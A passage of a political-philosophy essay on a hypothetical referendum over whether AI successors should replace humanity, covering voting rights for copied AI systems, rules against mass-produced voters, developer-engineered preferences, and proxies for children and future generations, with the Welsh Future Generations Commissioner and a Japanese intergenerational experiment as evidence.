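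Whether copies should count separately depends partly on what voting is for. If its purpose is to find the right answer, as in Tännsjö's epistemic model, a billion minds that reason identically are no more useful than one, because they all make the same mistakes. If its purpose is to add up preferences, Sebo thinks their identical reasoning wouldn't matter, because each copy would have its own interests, just as identical twins do.

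### Limits on mass-produced voters

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the production. In their earlier paper, they propose judging the fairness of such rules by whether people would accept them if humans had the same abilities. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit births. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most clones.

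One possible rule gives a single vote to each lineage, meaning an original system and all its copies. A billion copies would then have no more power than one system. But copies that have spent ten years in different jobs may disagree about almost everything, and they would still share one vote. The rule is also easy to evade, because a developer could train thousands of slightly different systems and claim that each began a new lineage. Officials might respond by giving less weight to voters who closely resemble each other, but a campaigner could then make the systems differ in ways that don't affect their political views, such as their favourite colours.

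Shulman and Bostrom suggest a related rule, under which anyone who makes duplicates must share their voting power with them. After thirty doublings, each system would have about a billionth of a vote. The rule removes any advantage in copying and lets copies that disagree vote differently. But if the copies are persons, the rule is harsh on them, because none of them chose to be one of a billion. Human parents don't lose part of their vote when they have a child, and this difference is defensible mainly because no parent can have a billion children.

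A cap would limit all AI voters together to a fixed share of the total vote. With 8 billion human voters, an AI bloc capped at a tenth would have about 890 million votes, and C would still win if every one of them went to R. With a cap of an eighth, the bloc could have more than 1.1 billion votes, and R could win. A cap of one ninth would produce a tie if the whole bloc voted for R. Anyone who knew roughly how people intended to vote could therefore determine the winner by choosing the cap. Companies would still have a reason to copy their AI systems, because the company with the most copies would control most of the AI vote.

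The last approach is to limit the creation of voters. Officials could close the electoral roll on a date before the referendum is announced, so that systems made after that date have no vote. This wrongs fewer beings than reducing the votes of systems already on the roll, since it mostly removes a reason for making new ones. Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of illegal copies, partly to discourage people from making them. Enforcement would be intrusive, though, and they think society will need to monitor even privately owned computers that can run digital minds.

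Officials would also need a rule for stored systems. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the most advanced AI systems when their work ends, in case people later want to revive them. A saved system is not running, but it is more like a coma patient than someone who never lived. If reviving it restored a right to vote, a company could start up a billion saved files just for the referendum. A closed roll combined with shared votes would prevent most of this manipulation. It would also leave AI voters with almost no influence over the result, which is acceptable only while their status remains so uncertain.

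### Who decides what an AI voter wants?

Even if AI votes were counted fairly, they might reflect only what the developers wanted. A reader commenting on an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, predicted that if digital minds could vote, powerful people would rapidly produce more of them to vote in their interests. The essay's author replied that he favoured handing power only to wise and virtuous AI, which a corporation presumably wouldn't control. The reader answered that a corporation could build a virtuous system, wait until people trusted it with power, and then rewrite it. This worry is serious for any system whose developer can still change it, and a secret ballot would offer no protection because the developer could change the system's opinions before the vote.

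Defenders of AI voters can reply that none of us chose our first values. Parents teach their children a religion, a set of loyalties and often a view about having children. A woman who votes for R because successionists raised her still has the right to vote. Shulman and Bostrom add that developers have no neutral option, because any way of training a system gives it some set of preferences. Emma's lack of political opinions is as much a product of design as strong opinions would be. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that engineering preferences could do less psychological damage to an AI than to a child. A child engineered to have certain desires might have other inclinations that conflict with them, and grow up guilty or frustrated, but a developer might be able to build a mind without that conflict.

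So a designed preference can be real, and having one doesn't rule out that a system is someone. But the comparison with upbringing fails because developers have far more control than parents. Schools, friends and adolescence also shape a mother's children, who may well vote against her. A developer can test a thousand versions of a system, choose the one that favours R, copy it a billion times, and revise it if it turns out wrong. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone could also experiment on one copy until they found a way to manipulate it, then use the same method on every other exact copy.

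This therefore partly harms other human voters. If a company's owner can supply a billion ballots, she is no longer the political equal of a neighbour who has only one. The same applies to C's supporters. Shulman and Bostrom discuss whether it would be permissible to engineer new minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans, and they think this could be defensible as a compromise. But training a billion systems to vote for humanity would also be ballot-stuffing, and a rule against designed votes would have to exclude those systems too.

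*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests design standards that might help. Sentient digital minds would have to be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say when they wanted to leave their situation. For a referendum, inspectors could also check that a system can disagree with its developer, and could forbid changes to it during the campaign. The ban would prevent last-minute editing but would not undo earlier shaping.

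Weighting votes by stake would make the problem worse. Shulman and Bostrom explain that a digital mind could have a preference for almost anything, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. A developer could make one that cared only about R. With children included, C leads the weighted count by 16.5 billion units, so 16.5 million such systems with 1,000 units each at stake would produce a tie. Officials would struggle to check how much each system had at stake. If someone multiplied the strength of all a being's preferences by 1,000, it would still make the same choices, so officials could not detect the change from its behaviour.

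### Voting on one's own inheritance

Many people would object that AI voters had a conflict of interest, since they would be helping to decide whether AI should inherit the world, much as a judge can't hear a case about her own inheritance. The obvious reply is that humans would have one too, because they would be voting on the survival of their own species. If an interest in the result disqualified voters, none of the world's 8 billion people could vote either.

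The reply is convincing up to a point. Voters don't have to be impartial as jurors do, and nobody expects pensioners to abstain when the issue is pensions. The all-affected principle gives people a say because they have an interest in the result. One could still distinguish voting to keep what you have from voting yourself something new, but Britain's voters before the Reform Act could have drawn the same distinction between themselves and the people they excluded.

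The objection also wrongly assumes that R would make existing systems the successors. An existing system that voted for R out of sympathy with other AI would be much like a childless man who voted for C out of loyalty to humanity. It would have a more personal interest if the successors were upgraded versions of itself. Whether it would survive such an upgrade or merely have a descendant is the same sort of question that makes copies hard to count.

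Part of the conflict comes from the all-or-nothing ballot. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They think ordinary people might find this at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because advanced AI would make the total so large. Human and digital voters who cared mainly about their own share could support this split, which leaves something for both sides.

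The more serious conflicts of interest arise before the vote. A company that expected to profit from R should not be allowed to supply AI voters, although its directors could cast their own ballots. Humans who wanted C would have a reason to make the tests of consciousness and agency too hard for any machine to pass. Officials could reduce that temptation by settling the tests before anyone asked the AI systems how they would vote, though the systems' developers could probably guess the answers.

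## Who could speak for those who cannot vote?

Existing AI systems can at least answer questions about the referendum, but two-year-olds, future humans and AI successors can't. The interests of those last three groups can influence the vote only if somebody else speaks for them.

The proportionality principle can cover people who can't use power themselves, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive it from a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should have effective representation, weighted by what each person has at stake. Proportional power follows if we add that people should represent themselves whenever they can. When someone can't, the trustee most likely to take correct account of their interests uses their share of power. A person and their trustee can also divide the share. If a girl of fifteen had 5 units at stake and three-fifths of an adult's competence, she would cast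 3 units herself and her trustee would cast the other 2. In practice, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use an age limit, because one that applies to every child doesn't insult any of them.

### Could the whole electorate be the trustee?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread the representation of children equally over all voters. They accept parents as trustees for many decisions, but not for the main political issues. Parents usually know what their child needs this year, but they have no special insight into the child's long-term political interests. Even in education, the state and its teachers limit what parents may decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the case for equal representation by all voters is even stronger for future generations. Most voters have children or may yet have some, and it would be insulting to design institutions on the assumption that the rest don't care about the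 future. That assumption might also be self-fulfilling, because people may stop caring if nobody expects them to care.

Arrhenius's complaint that they never show why the electorate would be a suitable trustee is serious here. Sharing the children's 2 billion votes among 6 billion adults gives each adult one and a third votes. If adults use the extra third as they use their own vote, R wins by about 4.67 billion to 3.33 billion, the same 58 per cent as when the children have no votes.

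The result is worse for future humans. Suppose votes are weighted by stake, and existing can be better than never existing, so that future humans have 5,000 billion units at stake. Sharing these out gives each adult about 833 units to cast on behalf of future humans, far more than the adult's own 1 or 4 units. With the children's units shared out too, R wins by 2,926 billion to about 2,098 billion. Most of the weight behind R would belong to future humans, and it would help to prevent them from ever living.

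Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that trustees are supposed to use this power for the people they represent. If every adult did so, all 5,000 billion units would go to C, but a single honest person could cast them just as well. Dividing the power among many trustees protects against one who is corrupt or eccentric, but not against a bias that most adults share, and in this referendum 3.5 billion adults stand to gain from R.

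### Parents, reserved seats and commissioners

The alternative is to have particular people represent those who cannot vote. Arrhenius, in Bowman's volume, credits Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren with first proposing, in 1983, that proxies represent future people. Two political theorists later proposed ways to elect such proxies to a legislature. In 1996 Andrew Dobson suggested that members of groups committed to environmental sustainability should elect them. In 2005 Kristian Ekeli proposed instead that every citizen get a second vote to elect them.

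| Design | Who chooses the proxy | How the proxy learns the interests | What power the proxy has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra votes for parents | nobody, since having a child is enough | from knowing the child | one more vote for each child |
| Dobson's reserved seats | members of environmental groups | from those groups' aims | votes in the legislature |
| Ekeli's reserved seats | all citizens, with a second vote | from parties devoted to the future | votes, and a power to delay bills |
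| A commissioner | the state | from research and from living people | a voice but no vote |

Whether parental votes would help the children depends on how parents cast them. If parents cast every child's vote for the child's own interest, C wins by 4.5 billion to 3.5 billion. If they repeat their own vote, C wins only if more than three-quarters of the children have parents who already support it. A secret ballot would hide which they had done. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are probably right that a mother can't tell any better than a stranger whether her toddler will want children at thirty. But she has a stronger motive to get the answer right, especially compared with strangers who would gain from R.

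Parental votes do nothing directly for people born centuries from now. *Representing Future Generations* (Thompson 2010) suggests they might still encourage politicians to look further ahead. Thompson is more critical of reserved seats. Nobody can set their number in proportion to the population they represent, so proposals usually settle on an arbitrary figure such as two, which is too few to have much influence. Dobson's scheme also gives members of the chosen groups two votes and everyone else one. Ekeli restores equality by giving everyone two votes, but the government would then have to regulate strictly which groups count as devoted to future generations, to keep ordinary parties from exploiting the second vote.

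In the replacement vote, that regulator would have enormous power. A successionist party could sincerely claim to be devoted to the future. If the regulator admitted the party, the seats for the future might go to people who wanted no more humans to be born. If the regulator refused, it would have decided that only a human future counts, which is a large part of the question before voters.

### What commissioners have been able to do

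A commissioner who can speak but not vote raises fewer of these problems, mainly because the office has so little power. *The Four-Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) argues for offices that represent the future citizens of their own states, with a different design for each country. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and Stephen Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* describes the role as the only one of its kind established by law. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, wrote in *A Warning from the Future* (2026) that his job is to challenge the government on its obligations to future generations.

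The law behind his office, the Well-being of Future Generations Act, may have helped to stop a motorway. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a six-lane road around Newport because it would irreversibly damage a nature reserve, although a public inquiry had found that the road was in the public interest. Walker gives the Act part of the credit, as Emily Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. But the cost had also risen to more than £1.6 billion, so it is hard to know whether Drakeford would have cancelled the road without the Act. The Act has also helped at least one business, a seaweed farm that used it to win an appeal against a short-term licence.

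Walker has also asked for a pause in approvals of AI data centres, though he can't impose one himself. According to Stephen Price in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, Walker commissioned a poll in which 66 per cent of people in Wales were concerned about the water and energy the centres would use. He also met school pupils, including a fourteen-year-old who asked him whether there would be enough of both. Consulting the young is probably as close as a proxy can get to consulting people who haven't been born. It would work less well for a proxy representing kinds of machines that nobody has designed yet.

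Public bodies can ignore Walker. He urges all 55 that the Act covers to pay the living wage, but only 19 are accredited for doing so, up from 12, according to London Loves Business' *Low-paid Welsh workers cannot afford to face the next economic shock*. In Nation.Cymru's *Wales risks 'long-term damage' to cultural opportunities without new law*, he says public funding for culture has fallen by 17 per cent since the Act became law, but he can only recommend a new law to protect it. Most of the evidence for the office's successes comes from the office itself. In Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*, Walker tells Welsh politicians that they too speak for people not yet born, including about 360,000 expected in the next twenty years.

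In 2001, Israel's parliament created a similar commission that could comment on bills and ask for time to prepare its opinions. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later repealed the law that created the commission.

Gregory and Maheshwari think such bodies face a dilemma. If politicians can abolish a council for future generations, cut its budget or disregard its advice, it can't protect the future from present voters. If politicians can't do these things, the council's members answer only to their own idea of what posterity wants, and no living person can remove them. That is more worrying when the council can veto ordinary policy for centuries. A proxy with only the right to speak before a single referendum would take no power from the voters, but it's unclear whether speaking would make any difference.

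### An experiment with an imaginary future generation

In *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested this with students at a Japanese university. They arranged groups of three in chains. The first group in each chain chose between a selfish option of 3,600 yen and a sustainable option of 2,700 yen. Each selfish choice reduced both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, while a sustainable choice left them unchanged. If every group chose selfishly, the first would receive 3,600 yen, the second 2,700, the third 1,800, and so on. Each group had ten minutes to choose and to agree how to divide the money.

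In seven of the twelve chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that came later. These representatives had no financial reason to do it well, because their pay still came from their own group's money. Of the 35 groups with a representative, 21 (60 per cent) chose the sustainable option, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28 per cent).

The representatives also seem to have persuaded other people. Among the ordinary members of their groups, 54 per cent ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without a representative. But telling people to speak for the future doesn't ensure that they will, since 10 of the 33 representatives whose final view was clear favoured the selfish option.

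A questionnaire measured how much the students cared about other people's outcomes. In groups where all three members scored as generous, the representative made no clear difference: 8 of 14 groups with a representative made the sustainable choice, compared with 7 of 16 without. Among the other groups, 13 of 21 with a representative made that choice, compared with none of the 9 without. This gives some hope that a proxy could influence selfish voters, though nine groups is a very small sample.

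Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The difference between 60 and 28 per cent is also less certain than it looks, because the main test treated the 60 decisions as independent even though each group could read the earlier choices in its chain on a whiteboard.

Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) ran a version of the experiment in which people decided alone, and reported their result in the title, *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*. This study is a follow-up rather than an independent replication, because Saijo also worked on the original experiment and a study of people deciding alone can't test whether a representative persuades a group.

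*Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two much larger studies with the same type of game, involving 1,393 and 1,781 people. People chose more sustainably when later members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when another group would. This held both for Japanese and Chinese nationality and for groups the researchers had made up. A proxy for AI successors would presumably meet at least as much resistance as a proxy for foreigners, however good the successors' lives would be.

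Another, more basic difference between the game and the referendum is that the later groups in the game existed whichever option won. They were sitting in a waiting room where the other students could see them, and everyone knew they wanted more money. So a representative only had to remind the others of people who were already there.

### Trustees of power instead of welfare

Thompson would give proxies a narrower job. We can be fairly sure that future citizens won't want foul air, but not that they will want national parks. The non-identity problem also makes it hard to act for their welfare. He therefore wants the living to act as trustees of the democratic process, not of future citizens' welfare. The living should leave later citizens at least as much ability to make collective decisions as they have now. He compares this to John Locke's rule that people may take land for their own use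 if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A more demanding version would have the living give later citizens as much control as they can without reducing their own.

He models an office to protect this trust on the Roman tribunes, who could veto laws on behalf of the common people. A modern equivalent might be an independent commission or an assembly of ordinary citizens, like the one in British Columbia that spent nine months considering electoral reform. Thompson's trustees could temporarily stop a measure that seriously threatened later citizens' democratic powers, but an independent court would have to review the challenge. The trustees could also make a government publish its justification for any such harm. In the referendum, officials might be unable to announce R until they had explained to a court how today's children could ever reconsider it.

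Such a trustee could not approve R, even under Thompson's less demanding principle, because R would leave today's children with less control than present voters have. If R wins, then in about fifty years, when the youngest women are past having children, today's children will no longer be able to choose between R and C as present adults can. The trust has beneficiaries even though almost nobody would be born after R, because today's children exist whichever option wins and will be citizens for decades. This argument makes no claim on behalf of the unborn, so the non-identity problem doesn't affect it.

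The principle also counts against part of C, which forbids anyone from ever making AI successors. A trustee should accept C only if later voters could lift that ban. Gregory and Maheshwari's view that no generation may permanently bind later ones leads to the same conclusion, although their criticism is of longtermist institutions, not replacement.

A trustee might approve replacement in a much stranger case, where people had freely stopped having children for twenty years, everyone alive had grown up, and all of them then voted to let humanity die out. No younger citizen would lose a power that the voters had enjoyed. Anyone who still objected would have to do so for the sake of humanity itself or of people who could have lived, and Thompson's trust protects neither as such.

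### Could AI citizens inherit the trust?

A successionist might say that R does have beneficiaries, namely the 1,000 billion AI successors. Thompson's account leaves some room for this view. He assumes that a democratic state will exist in the future, but not that it will resemble any present one. He also argues that a country's distant future citizens may well descend from people living elsewhere today. He had human foreigners in mind, but if ancestry matters so little, a defender of AI citizens will ask why future citizens need human ancestors at all.

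*Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a related way around the non-identity problem: giving rights to future persons as a type instead of as particular individuals. It mentions human beings as a class, which would eventually have no members under R. If the type were citizens, AI successors could belong to it. Both types avoid the problem equally well, so avoiding it is no reason to prefer one to the other.

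AI successors could inherit the trust only if they governed themselves. R guarantees them good lives but not a democracy. If a single system made every decision for them, Thompson's trustee would have failed, however happy they were. Even a perfect AI democracy wouldn't answer the complaint on behalf of today's children, who would grow old as a shrinking minority without the power to continue their own line. If a pandemic were going to wipe out humanity anyway, leaving a working democracy to AI citizens might be a good way to honour the trust. That is a reason to prepare AI heirs in case of a disaster, as Lavazza and Vilaça propose, but not to vote for R.

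### Two proxies whose clients can't both exist

Suppose officials ignore Thompson and appoint one proxy for the welfare of future humans and another for the welfare of AI successors. Their position would differ from that of lawyers appointed for two children in a custody case. Both children will still exist after the ruling, so their lawyers can look for an arrangement that suits them both, and a child whose lawyer did badly can complain later. In the referendum, each proxy represents beings who would never exist if the other side won. The ballot offers no compromise for the proxies to negotiate, and if one lost through carelessness, its clients would never exist to complain.

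Any decision about the proxies' power could also settle the referendum. If they have equal numbers of votes, they cancel out and the living decide. If their votes reflect the number and stakes of their clients, the proxy for AI successors outvotes everyone, as Arrhenius's guardian angels did. In an adults-only vote, C wins if the proxy for future humans has just over 1 billion more votes than the proxy for AI successors. An office on the Welsh model would represent only future humans, which would simply favour C.

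A proxy for future humans would be better informed than a proxy for the AI successors, because it can draw on thousands of years of experience of what people need. The successors' proxy would depend on the companies that hoped to build them, which would know most about them but might also profit from R. Those companies could even design the successors to want whatever the proxy had said they would want. The proxy's claims would then come true, but they would not be evidence of an interest that anyone needed to protect before the vote.

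If both proxies can speak but not vote, nobody has to decide how much voting power each should have. One could present evidence that AI successors would be conscious, the other could challenge it, and voters might learn from the exchange. It is uncertain whether they would vote differently, because nobody in Kamijo and colleagues' groups spoke for a rival set of successors.

Proxies for children have a much more ordinary task, because the 2 billion children exist whichever option wins, people already know a good deal about what children need, and many of them will live long enough to criticise whoever spoke for them. If the proxies cast full votes in the children's interest, C wins, and nobody has to decide what an unborn human or an unbuilt machine would have wanted.
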